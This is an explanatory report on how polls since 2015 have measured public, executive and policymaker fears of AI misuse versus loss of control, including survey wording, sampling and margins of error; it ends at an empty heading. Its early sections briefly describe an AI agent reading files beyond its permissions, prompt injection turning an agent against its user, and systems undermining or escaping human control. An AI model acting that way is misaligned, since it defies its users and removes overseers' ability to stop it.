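# Misuse or Loss of Control: How the Public, Executives and Policymakers Have Seen AI Risk Since 2015

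## Misuse, loss of control and how surveys tell them apart

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) tend to fear either what humans will do with it, such as fraud, cyberattacks or weapons development, or what AI systems will do on their own once nobody can stop them. Since about 2015, pollsters have asked the public, business executives and occasionally legislators and officials about both fears. The answers matter for policy because the remedies differ. A government worried about criminals will focus on the people who use AI, while one worried about runaway systems will focus on the companies that build them and may want to limit what those companies train or release.

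Few survey questions clearly separate fear of misuse from fear of loss of control, and the public can seem alarmed or indifferent in the same month depending on what pollsters ask.

### Who intends the harm, and who can still stop it

Most cases can be sorted by whether anyone intends the harm and whether people can still stop it. Misuse is harm that a person or group intentionally causes with AI. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. Operational risk is harm to an organisation from its own use of AI, such as errors, data leaks, lawsuits or failed investments. Nobody in the organisation intends this harm, and someone can usually stop it.

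| Case | Does anyone intend the harm? | Can people still stop it? | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster fakes an executive's voice to obtain a payment | Yes | Usually | Misuse |
| A company's chatbot makes a costly error | No | Yes | Operational risk |
| An AI agent exceeds its permissions and staff shut it down | No | Yes | Disputed |
| An AI system does harm and no one can shut it down | Not necessarily | No | Loss of control |

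The fraudster's deepfake, a synthetic recording or image of a real person, is easy to classify as misuse because the software does what its user wants and the user wants to commit a crime. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for governments, lists among recent AI failures a chatbot that offered bereaved passengers a reduced fare that did not exist. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline, Air Canada, to pay the passenger roughly 800 Canadian dollars. The chatbot gave false information, but the airline had not lost control of it, since it could always switch it off.

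The same report uses "loss of control" only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Such a scenario would require systems that can undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the access to do so. The report treats these scenarios as hypothetical, and experts disagree widely about how likely they are.

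The remaining case is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps with software tools and little supervision. Suppose it reads files it had no permission to read, and an engineer notices and shuts it down. On a strict reading, this is an operational failure rather than loss of control, because people stopped it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separates present-day misbehaviour from loss of control. People who object to this distinction look at the cause instead. The agent acted against its operators' intentions, as a runaway system would, and the engineer happened to be able to stop it. The incident is a warning about future agents if the engineer succeeded only because this one was not very capable, but it is an ordinary software fault if off switches will always work.

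AI experts disagree on this point. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 of them whether they agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". About a third did. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 and AI safety researchers 1.29, though there were at most about ten safety researchers, largely from Field's own fellowship programme. Experts who agreed with the statement also tended to think of future AI as a tool without its own goals. Whether someone reads the shut-down agent as a fault in a tool or as an early case of something worse depends on whether they see AI as a tool or an agent. Journalists often call any such event a "rogue AI" incident without considering which it is.

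Some cases have features of both misuse and loss of control. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database, and an agent that reads them starts working against its user. This looks to the user like loss of control, but it counts as misuse because an attacker intended the harm. A person might also deliberately instruct a system to escape human control, and misuse would then lead to loss of control.

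Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, whatever the cause. That cause could be terrorists with an AI-designed virus (misuse) or an AI system that nobody can shut down (loss of control). When a pollster asks whether AI might end humanity, people who fear either one give the same answer, so the survey doesn't show which one they fear.

### Where the split came from

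The fear that machines could escape human control is as old as computing, and Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised it. It reached a mass audience in 2014. That summer, *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that a machine much more intelligent than people would have reason to resist interference with almost any goal it had, so its makers might get only one chance to choose the goal well. In October the entrepreneur Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably the biggest existential threat to humanity, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Both then signed an open letter released in January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit. The letter was much milder than their statements, calling for research to make AI systems beneficial and ensure that they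 do what people want. Many working AI researchers also signed it.

Misuse got its own founding text three years later, in February 2018, when Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 colleagues from universities, nonprofits and the AI company OpenAI published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The report looked about five years ahead and covered only intentional harm. They argued that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible, and let attackers aim more precisely while staying harder to identify. Their scenarios included automated phishing emails, drones turned into weapons and fake videos of politicians. None of these required an AI that was superintelligent or disobeyed its users. From then on, policymakers could draw on separate literatures about deliberate misuse and about AI systems that don't do what people intend.

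### Five ways to put the question

An open question leaves respondents to name the risk themselves. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about 1,450 British adults to "list three things that you think would be most likely" to wipe out humanity within a century. People answer such questions with whatever comes to mind first, and an estimated 9% named AI. When the question is already about AI, people mention everyday harms most often. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), Americans who rated AI's risks as high gave their main reason in their own words, and more of them cited the erosion of human skills and relationships than control or criminal use.

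Researchers then sort the open answers into categories, which can mix fears of misuse with fears of losing control. Pew illustrates worries about control by quoting a man who thinks that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI". His complaint is about slow regulation, and he does not mention a machine that resists being shut down. Rethink Priorities put any reference to robots or AI in a single category, so it counted fears of AI weapons together with fears of runaway AI.

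The polling company YouGov has used a different format in Britain since 2016. It shows people a list and asks them to select up to three items that are "the most likely to cause human extinction". The ten causes in YouGov's *Survey Results* (2022) include nuclear war, the bees dying out, an alien invasion and "Robots / artificial intelligence". Alongside these, AI looks like a threat in its own right, so respondents probably think more of machines turning on people than of criminals using chatbots. The format also favours whatever is in the news. YouGov's *Nuclear fears rise among extinction worries* (2022) records an 18-point jump for nuclear war after Russia invaded Ukraine.

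Putting AI on the list also seems to raise its share. The figure was 17% in YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), nearly double what Rethink Priorities found a year later with an open question. The two surveys differ in other ways too. Almost all of Rethink Priorities' respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's picked about two on average. That should have made all of Rethink Priorities' figures higher, but although its figure for climate change was higher, its figure for AI was lower. Rethink Priorities speculates that people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list and find it plausible, or that they may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly.

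When respondents rate their concern about a danger, they do not have to choose it over others. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans "How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility" that AI would bring the human race to an end. In a follow-up poll, one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction, including asteroids and aliens. Slightly more people were concerned about extinction through AI than about extinction from any cause, which is illogical, since the general danger includes the particular one. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the habit of finding a specific story more believable than the general claim that contains it. Ratings therefore tend to produce high figures for whatever danger the pollster names, and extinction and loss of control look most alarming in this format.

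A forced-choice question makes people say which of two things concerns them more. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the options were AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". More people tend to choose misuse in this format, perhaps because they have more experience of human malice than of machines that disobey. But someone terrified of both prospects can give the same answer as someone who barely cares about either, so a forced choice shows which fear is greater but not how strong either one is. Quinnipiac's options also don't quite match the definitions of misuse and loss of control, because an autonomous agent that does some harm before an engineer shuts it down fits the second option without being a loss of control. Other pairings don't help to tell the two apart. In 2022 YouGov asked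 Britons to choose between an environmental cause of extinction and "technology (e.g. artificial intelligence or nuclear weaponry)", which leaves no way to separate concern about AI from concern about nuclear weapons.

Pollsters can also compare AI with other political issues. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) uses a typical wording, "which would you say is the biggest issue facing the country today". This measures salience, or how high an issue ranks among people's concerns or voting priorities. The cost of living ranks high, while AI gets 1% of first choices. In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), from a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, Americans could name up to five problems for the government to work on, which makes lesser worries more likely to be mentioned. Neither question separates misuse or loss of control from other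 concerns about AI, since a voter who names AI may be thinking about jobs.

People can rate an AI risk as likely and still rank AI low among their concerns. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but 6% put AI among their top two issues. Both figures reflect real opinions, since a person can believe in a distant catastrophe and still vote on more immediate issues, such as grocery prices.

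### What "concerned" measures

Critics raised a more specific objection to YouGov's concern question soon after it appeared. The phrase "how concerned are you about the possibility" can ask how worried people are, given both how likely and how bad they think extinction through AI would be, or it can ask only how bad it would be. Almost everyone thinks human extinction would be very bad, so under the second reading, someone who puts the probability at one in a million can still honestly answer "very concerned". People also answer the question they think the pollster means to ask, and may use their answer to signal that the subject matters. Critics expected these effects to raise reported concern somewhat.

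YouGov ran a second poll within weeks, partly in response to feedback on the first. It first asked how likely AI was to end humanity and let people answer that this was impossible. It then asked everyone who had not given that answer how concerned they were. It also moved a question about pausing AI research to after the extinction questions. The result hardly changed, with 46% at least somewhat concerned both times, so the first result did not depend on forcing people to take the danger for granted or priming them to be afraid. The ambiguity remains, because the concern question was worded in much the same way.

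The separate question about likelihood is more useful here. For AI, 44% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 46% were concerned, so the ambiguity may not inflate the headline figure by much. For an "act of God", the figures were 62% and 42%, so respondents do not treat "concerned" as another word for "likely".

"Somewhat likely" is vague too, and numerical estimates give a different impression. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was around 1%, while the median was around 15%. A fair number of people who tell pollsters they are concerned may well put the odds very low. The clearest way to distinguish worry from perceived likelihood is to ask about each separately, as Rethink Priorities (2023) did in a poll of 2,444 US adults in April 2023.

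Wording does not always matter this much. In its second poll, YouGov randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development: one with no arguments, one with the supporters' case and one with both sides' cases. Support ranged from 57% to 61%. The type of question is probably a bigger concern than an occasional loaded phrase.

### Who answers

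How the pollster found the respondents also matters. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the population, so nearly everyone has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac uses this method, and its March 2026 AI poll reached 1,397 randomly selected US adults by phone, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. The pollster picks volunteers to match the population, then weights their answers so that under-represented groups count for more.

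The margin of error describes how far a poll result may differ from the true figure because of random sampling. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is about 0.98/√*n*. The September 2026 poll by AP-NORC (2026) had 2,140 respondents, which by that formula gives 2.1 percentage points. AP-NORC published 2.9 because weighting reduces precision, making those 2,140 interviews about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140. Smaller groups have larger margins, at 4.7 points for Republicans, 4.3 for Democrats and 6.6 for everyone else. The margin for the difference between the two parties is √(4.7² + 4.3²) ≈ 6.4 points, so a five-point gap between them on an AI question could easily be chance. Similarly, two polls with margins of 2.9 points need to differ by about four points to suggest a real change over time.

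Opt-in polls also publish margins of error, but these depend on volunteers thinking like non-volunteers of the same age, education and past vote. There is some reason to doubt this for AI. YouGov found that 63% of people who often use AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of people who never use them. If members of online panels use AI more than their neighbours do, the headline figure will be too high, and a larger sample will not fix that. In a similar case, Patrick Sturgis and Jouni Kuha showed in 2022 that online surveys in Britain gave much higher estimates of gambling harm than face-to-face ones, plausibly because people who gamble online are also easy to reach online. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) weighted its 5,154 online respondents by internet use as well as the usual demographics,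 which should help, though frequent AI users may still be overrepresented. Probability samples have a weakness too, because most people pollsters call do not pick up.

Surveys of executives usually fall short of either standard. A pollster who wants the general public can draw random phone numbers or addresses and check the result against a census. No comparable register lists executives by seniority, industry and size of firm, so researchers tend to rely on clients, business contacts or commercial panels of people who say they hold senior jobs. Without a known population, researchers have no reliable basis for weighting the answers, and a margin of error means little. Busy people also ignore questionnaires. Field's survey, which was of AI experts rather than executives, illustrates the problem, with a response rate of about 10% from 1,090 emails. Nobody can tell from the answers whether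 worried people replied more readily than unworried ones.

Consultancies and software companies pay for many executive surveys and sell help with the problems the surveys identify. The questions also tend to be about risks to the respondent's own organisation, which steers answers towards operational risk. Academic work provides little further evidence on executives' views. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found only ten about business.

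## Public fear of losing control of AI, 2015 to 2026

Pollsters have rarely asked the public about losing control of AI in the same words twice. They have repeated a question about human extinction, but it doesn't separate fear of misuse from fear of losing control, so its trends are an imperfect guide to how many people fear losing control. Even these trends are scarce, because most surveys of opinion about AI are one-offs, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out.

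The few survey series show different trends. The share of Britons who pick AI from a list of likely causes of human extinction rose from 5% in 2016 to 17% in 2023. The share of Americans concerned that AI will end the human race fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, then climbed back to 45% by April 2026. But when Americans are asked to name causes of extinction themselves, the share who mention AI has risen in every survey, from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in 2026.

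### Early baselines

In 2015 Monmouth University polled about 1,000 American adults by phone, and 44% were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race. When Monmouth repeated the question in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 55% were. Samples of this size would not normally differ by 11 points by chance. But two polls are too few to show whether worry grew steadily over the eight years or jumped at the end.

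In a YouGov poll for the British Science Association in early 2016, 36% of Britons said AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. Later that year, only 5% picked AI from YouGov's list of likely causes of extinction. YouGov polled the same public twice within months, so most of that gap must come from the format of the questions.

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an early American survey, *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, in 2019. YouGov interviewed 2,000 adults for it in June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe described a future "high-level machine intelligence" that would outperform the typical human at almost all economically relevant tasks, and asked how it would affect humanity in the long run. Of the respondents, 26% expected a good outcome and 34% expected harm, including 12% who chose the worst option, an extremely bad outcome that might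 include extinction.

Zhang and Dafoe's survey is evidence that a minority of Americans already took the worst case seriously four years before ChatGPT. Its 12% isn't comparable with the 46% who told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, so the two figures don't show that fear nearly quadrupled. Zhang and Dafoe asked people for their single best guess about the outcome, and someone who expects AI to turn out well can still be concerned that it won't.

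### Britain's list of extinction causes

YouGov first showed Britons its list in September 2016 and asked them to pick up to three causes. Nuclear war came first (Curtis, 2016, *Brits agree with Donald Trump*), and 26% chose a meteor strike, about five times as many as chose AI.

| Wave | Picked robots or AI | Picked nuclear war | Picked climate change | Want government plans for AI threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
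| September 2016 | 5% | 38% | 31% | 27% |
| January 2022 | 7% | 43% | 42% | 43% |
| 2023 | 17% | 55% | 38% | 64% |

Rounding and sampling error could explain much of the move from 5% to 7%, but the later rise of ten points is far too large for that. Nearly all of that rise came after February 2022, when YouGov repeated the question after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and AI was still at 7%. AI was the only cause on the list to gain between that poll and the 2023 one, according to YouGov (2023).

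More Britons picked AI as a possible cause of extinction, but the share who thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime was about one in ten, the same as the year before. So their view of what might cause extinction seems to have changed, but not their view of how likely it is. In a separate YouGov survey around the same time, 17% said their first thoughts about AI concerned its apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought first of everyday effects such as those on jobs.

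The last column of the table suggests that unease was building well before ChatGPT. Support for government contingency plans against robots or AI rose 16 points between 2016 and January 2022, which YouGov noted was the biggest change for any threat on the list. The pick-three question hardly showed this rise, because AI can become a more plausible threat to many people without overtaking nuclear war, climate change or a pandemic. It is easy to agree that the government should have a plan, and in YouGov's January 2022 tables 15% wanted one for an alien invasion and 20% for a religious apocalypse. Those figures give a rough idea of how many people will back a plan for anything, and support for an AI plan was far higher.

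YouGov repeated the British question in January 2025 with a sample of 2,225 adults, according to Field's *Likelihood of various human extinction events*, an entry in a database of religious polling. Shawcroft's *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, an article for a London disarmament campaign, reports that two thirds picked nuclear war but gives no figure for AI. YouGov reported that 75% of Britons in a December 2025 survey were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. That figure cannot extend the series, because the survey asked about AI alone and a "threat to humanity" need not mean extinction.

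When YouGov (2025) put the list question to Americans in August 2025, 16% picked AI, close to the British figure from two years earlier. Six weeks later it was 12%, in a YouGov (2025) survey about the Rapture, the belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven at the end of the world. Allowing for weighting, the difference is about two standard errors, which is near the limit of what chance would usually produce. Either the samples differed by chance or people think about extinction differently after ten questions on God, the Bible and the Book of Revelation. Both possibilities are a reason not to read much into a change of a few points between any two waves.

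The three-pick limit also distorts who appears to be afraid of AI. In the August 2025 survey, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI, but 56% of Democrats used a pick on climate change, against 12% of Republicans, which left Republicans with more picks for other risks. British voters showed the same pattern in January 2022, when 10% of Conservatives and 6% of Labour voters picked AI, while Labour voters were twice as likely to pick climate change. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports a similar pattern in the Rethink Priorities survey that let people name their own three causes. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, and Elsey and Moss suspected that this was partly because few of them had named climate change. Ratings of concern, which don't limit people to three causes, now show more concern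 about AI on the American left than on the right.

### American concern about AI ending the human race

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI could end the human race. In April 2023, 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46% (YouGov, 2023). The total fell to 43% in a survey of 1,989 adults that November (YouGov, 2023). It was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults that ended on 3 December 2024, according to the trade publication MarketingProfs. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025), then 45% in a survey that ended on 2 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

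The recent waves each have about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error close to 4 points, so two waves need to differ by about five and a half points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The fall between April 2023 and December 2024 and the recovery from 36% to 45% are both well above that threshold, while the jump between March and June 2025 is only just above it. The changes from 36% to 37% and from 43% to 45% are too small to distinguish from chance. Concern fell by about ten points after the spring of 2023 and had regained nearly all of that three years later.

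Most of the change seems to have come from people with mild views. The share who were very concerned was 19% in April 2023, 18% that November, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in April 2026. The share who were not very or not at all concerned rose from 40% to 47% during 2023, but had fallen to 38% by April 2026. "Not sure" answers rose from 13% in the first wave to 18% in the latest. Among people who gave an opinion, 53% were concerned in April 2023, 48% in November 2023 and 54% in April 2026.

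The surveys containing this question have changed. In April 2023 it was the last of three questions. In April 2026 it was the thirtieth that YouGov reported, after items on deepfakes, harmful weapons and the use of deadly force by military AI, which might have made respondents anxious. YouGov got the same 46% when it changed the question order in 2023, which is somewhat reassuring, but that test didn't include a long list of alarming possibilities. The recent samples also cover adult citizens rather than all adults, which probably matters less.

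Concern about AI ending humanity has almost certainly risen among liberals since 2023, but it has not measurably changed among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By about September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The 19-point rise among liberals is well outside the margin of error, which is about seven points for a group of 300 people within a YouGov sample. The two groups did not clearly differ in 2023, but liberals are now more likely to be concerned. Similarly, in a September poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious.

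People who find extinction far-fetched may still worry about milder losses of control. In the April 2026 survey, 57% were very concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making" and another 23% were somewhat concerned. Three times as many people were very concerned about this as about extinction. The phrase covers machines escaping supervision, but it also covers a bank manager who approves whatever loans the software recommends, and people can reverse the second. YouGov does not yet have a long series of answers to this question, though it would probably measure everyday unease about control better than the extinction question does.

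### Naming AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, surveys about 300 Americans, asking them to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, starting with the likeliest. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as "aware" of the risk, but not those who mention only "technology". The table shows the results from *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* beside YouGov's, which measure something different.

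| Date | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | Name AI among three causes of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | – | 7% |
| April 2023 | 46% | 12% |
| November 2023 | 43% | – |
| April 2024 | – | 15% |
| December 2024 | 36% | – |
| March 2025 | 37% | – |
| June 2025 | 43% | – |
| December 2025 | – | 24% |
| April 2026 | 45% | – |
| Summer 2026 | – | 34% |

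With samples this small, some of the changes between surveys could be due to chance. The standard error of a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *n* = 300, that is 2.5 percentage points for a share of 24% and 2.7 for a share of 34%. The standard error of the difference between two independent samples is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here √(2.5² + 2.7²) ≈ 3.7 points. The latest rise, from 24% to 34%, is therefore about 2.7 standard errors. If opinion had not changed, a difference that large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred pairs of surveys.

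| Step | Rise in points | Standard error of the difference | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% to 12% | 5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 12% to 15% | 3 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 15% to 24% | 9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 24% to 34% | 10 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

The step from 12% to 15% could easily be noise, but the rise from the first survey to the last is nearly nine standard errors, too large for sampling error to explain.

The Observatory also thinks the increase is speeding up, a conclusion it calls "somewhat more speculative". The rate rose from about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025 to about 1.25 afterwards, if the last two surveys were eight months apart. But both rates depend on the December 2025 figure. If that figure was a little low by chance, the earlier rise would look too slow and the later one too fast. Allowing for this, the two rates differ by only about 1.4 standard errors, so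 the acceleration may not be real, although awareness in this sample has clearly grown.

All of these calculations assume random sampling, which the Observatory did not use. It recruits through Prolific, a website where people take studies for pay, and accepts American adults who are fluent in English. Prolific participants probably read more about AI than other Americans do, and some of the site's tasks involve rating the output of AI systems. The trend could still be right if participants were always unrepresentative in the same way, although the level would be wrong. A change in the pool would distort the trend too, for instance if more members now work on AI tasks or have already taken surveys about AI risk.

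The Observatory acknowledges other weaknesses. Some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously. Otto, who reported the December 2025 survey for the Observatory, called the method rough and doubted that 24% meant much by itself. The survey can also count someone who just writes "robots" as aware, and someone who knows all about AI risk but ranks nuclear war, climate change and pandemics higher as unaware.

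Elsey and Moss's British survey is a partial check. They also used Prolific, but their sample was nearly five times as large, and they weighted the answers by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Their estimate for the summer of 2024 was 9%, lower than the Observatory's 15% for Americans that April. Differences between the countries, the weighting and the larger sample may each explain part of the gap. Nobody has made the comparison using the same method in both countries.

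### Why the two American series parted in 2024

Between 2023 and 2024 the share of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned fell, while the share who named AI unprompted seemed to rise from 12% to 15%. These results don't necessarily conflict. The rise may not have happened, and the Observatory has no survey between April 2024 and December 2025. YouGov's low point was in December 2024, so unprompted mentions could also have dipped that winter without being recorded.

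If the three-point rise in people naming AI and the ten-point fall in people saying they are concerned were both real, they could have occurred among different people. YouGov's total includes a large group who are only somewhat concerned and who may not think about AI until a pollster raises it. Some of them could have relaxed during 2024 after using chatbots for a year without incident, while people who already took the danger seriously could have become more likely to think of it unprompted.

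Familiarity might even push the two measures in opposite directions. An open question measures whether AI comes to mind as a cause of extinction, which is more likely when people have heard the idea repeatedly, whether or not they believe it. A question about concern measures how much the idea worries them, and a threat can become less frightening as it becomes better known. Most people can name asteroids as a danger, for example, without worrying much about them.

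Differences between the samples may also contribute. In YouGov's December 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, 13 points above the average. If Prolific's volunteers resemble that group more than the general public, the Observatory may have been surveying people who stayed worried while others became less so. It is not possible to tell from the data which of these explanations matters most. Both series have risen since mid-2025, but unprompted mentions have reached a new high, while YouGov's measure had only returned to its 2023 level by April 2026.

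Americans' general worry about AI rose between April 2023 and mid-2024, then barely changed through early 2025. Rethink Priorities asked Americans how much they worried about AI's effects on their lives and on society in April and June 2023, July to September 2024, and February to April 2025, when it surveyed about 5,600 adults. It measured change using the probability of superiority, which is roughly the chance that a random respondent from the later survey worries more than a random respondent from the earlier one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 means no change. The figure was 0.59 from April 2023 to early 2025, a modest but reliable increase, and 0.51 from mid-2024 to early 2025.

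By early 2025, 44% of Americans worried at least a fair amount. Rethink Priorities measured agreement that AI poses a significant danger on a scale from −3 to +3, and the average was 1.2, almost unchanged since the previous summer. YouGov's series was also flat from December 2024 to March 2025. Over the preceding year and a half, however, Americans had become more worried about AI in general but less concerned that it would kill everyone. Worries about everyday problems may have been replacing the more dramatic fears that followed ChatGPT.

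The rise in extinction concern in 2025 looks more like part of a general souring on AI than a growing fear of runaway machines in particular. YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Between March and June 2025, the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, declining creativity and reduced face-to-face contact each rose by about five points.

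Pew Research Center, which uses a probability sample, has a longer record of general concern about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) is based on interviews from June 2026. Among Americans under 30, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, while the share who felt more excited fell from 25% to 11% (TechRadar, 2026). Much of this concern is about jobs. Pew's data suggest that the broader rise in worry is not just caused by the use of opt-in panels, but they cannot confirm any particular trend in fear of losing control. Better trend data may come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which has begun asking a probability panel of about 1,300 Americans the same core questions about AI, with waves in February to March and June to July 2026.

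### Outside the United States and Britain

Elsewhere, repeated polls mostly measure general feelings about AI rather than fear of extinction or loss of control. The Existential Risk Observatory, however, put its open-ended question to Dutch respondents. Elsey and Moss report that about 11% named AI, compared with 7% in the first American survey. With samples of about 300, the four-point gap could well be due to chance.

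In the European Union, unease predates ChatGPT. Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, found that 70% of Europeans had a positive view of robots in 2012 and 64% in 2014. In 2017, when the question also covered AI, the figure was 61%. The change of wording makes the fall after 2014 hard to interpret, but a majority was favourable in all three years.

The polling company Ipsos has asked people in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. The average rose from 39% in a survey published in early 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2024. The British extinction series also jumped between 2022 and 2023, so that rise is less likely to have been unique to Britain. More than 60% of Britons, Canadians and Americans were nervous in 2023, but only about a quarter of Japanese respondents were in both 2023 and 2024. Ipsos recruits online, and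 in some poorer countries its respondents are more urban and educated than the population as a whole.

Asian publics look fairly relaxed in other surveys as well. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life, and 50% of Americans were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The 2019 World Risk Poll for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, found that 9% of people in China expected AI to do mostly harm over the next 20 years, compared with 47% in North America. These results are better evidence of how welcome AI is in Asia than of how safe people there think it is. The questions probably make people think of phones, jobs and public services, and people who like AI products may still fear a system that nobody can switch off.

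## Which the public fears more: people using AI or AI acting alone

When Americans are asked to choose, more of them fear people using AI than AI acting alone. In a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% had no opinion. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

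The 19-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. When two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ come from the same respondents, the standard error of the difference is √((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²)/*n*). For a simple random sample of 1,000 people, that is about 2.9 points here, so the margin of error is 5.6 points. The gap is more than three times as large, although weighting would widen the margin somewhat.

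The survival question, like most questions about extinction, doesn't name a cause, so people who mainly fear misuse can be concerned about survival and still choose humans. This helps explain how 73% can be concerned about survival when only 33% chose AI agents. Even if everyone who chose AI agents was concerned, they would account for only 33 of the 73 points, and people who chose neither option for at most 15. The other 25 points must come from people who chose humans. So at least a quarter of Americans chose humans and are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, which is nearly half of those who chose humans. The true figure is probably higher, since this calculation assumes that everyone else was concerned.

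The same arithmetic gives only a wide range for the people who chose agents. Those concerned about survival could account for anywhere from 6 to all 33 of the 33 percentage points. Some of the rest may have had smaller harms in mind, such as an agent wiping a hospital's records.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting alone. This slightly overstates the data, since making people choose between the two doesn't measure how much more one worries them.

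CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though this wasn't the most common worry in the poll. Only a third of Quinnipiac's respondents put autonomous agents first. The most likely reason for the difference is that people could tell CBS about more than one worry. CBS's "harm people" is also a lower bar than Quinnipiac's "harm to humanity", which could account for some of the difference.

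Quinnipiac's comparison comes from a single poll, so it can't show whether fear of autonomous AI is catching up with fear of misuse. The poll followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the figure for agents.

### Which people Americans have in mind

The word "humans" in Quinnipiac's question covers everyone from a teenager with a deepfake app to a foreign army. A YouGov survey of 2,177 adult citizens in February and March 2026 gives some idea of whom Americans distrust, though it asked about technology in general. Nine in ten trusted themselves at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, and 57% trusted individual people. Only 28% trusted foreign governments and 22% politicians.

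The parties also distrust different institutions. In that survey, 77% of Republicans but 47% of Democrats trusted the military to use technology responsibly, and 71% and 45% trusted law enforcement to do so. Two voters who both say they fear people using AI may therefore disagree about whom to restrain. One might want the police to have better tools against AI fraud, while the other might want to limit what the police do with AI.

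Some respondents who chose "humans" may have been thinking of AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, including 45% who have none. Someone who worries about what an AI company's chief executive will do with the technology would presumably want rules for the developer. Fear of misuse may therefore lead people to support rules for developers as well as users, so support for rules on developers does not necessarily reflect fear of runaway systems.

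People can also choose this option without fearing misuse in the strict sense, such as crimes or attacks. In an open-ended survey for *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), by the polling company Civiqs, one American wrote that AI itself wasn't scary but that capitalists who want to replace workers with it were. Civiqs counted this as a worry about jobs. If forced to choose, the same person would quite likely say they feared humans more than autonomous agents. The 52% probably includes a fair number of people who likewise blame humans for the effects of AI without having criminals in mind.

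### Both fears among other worries

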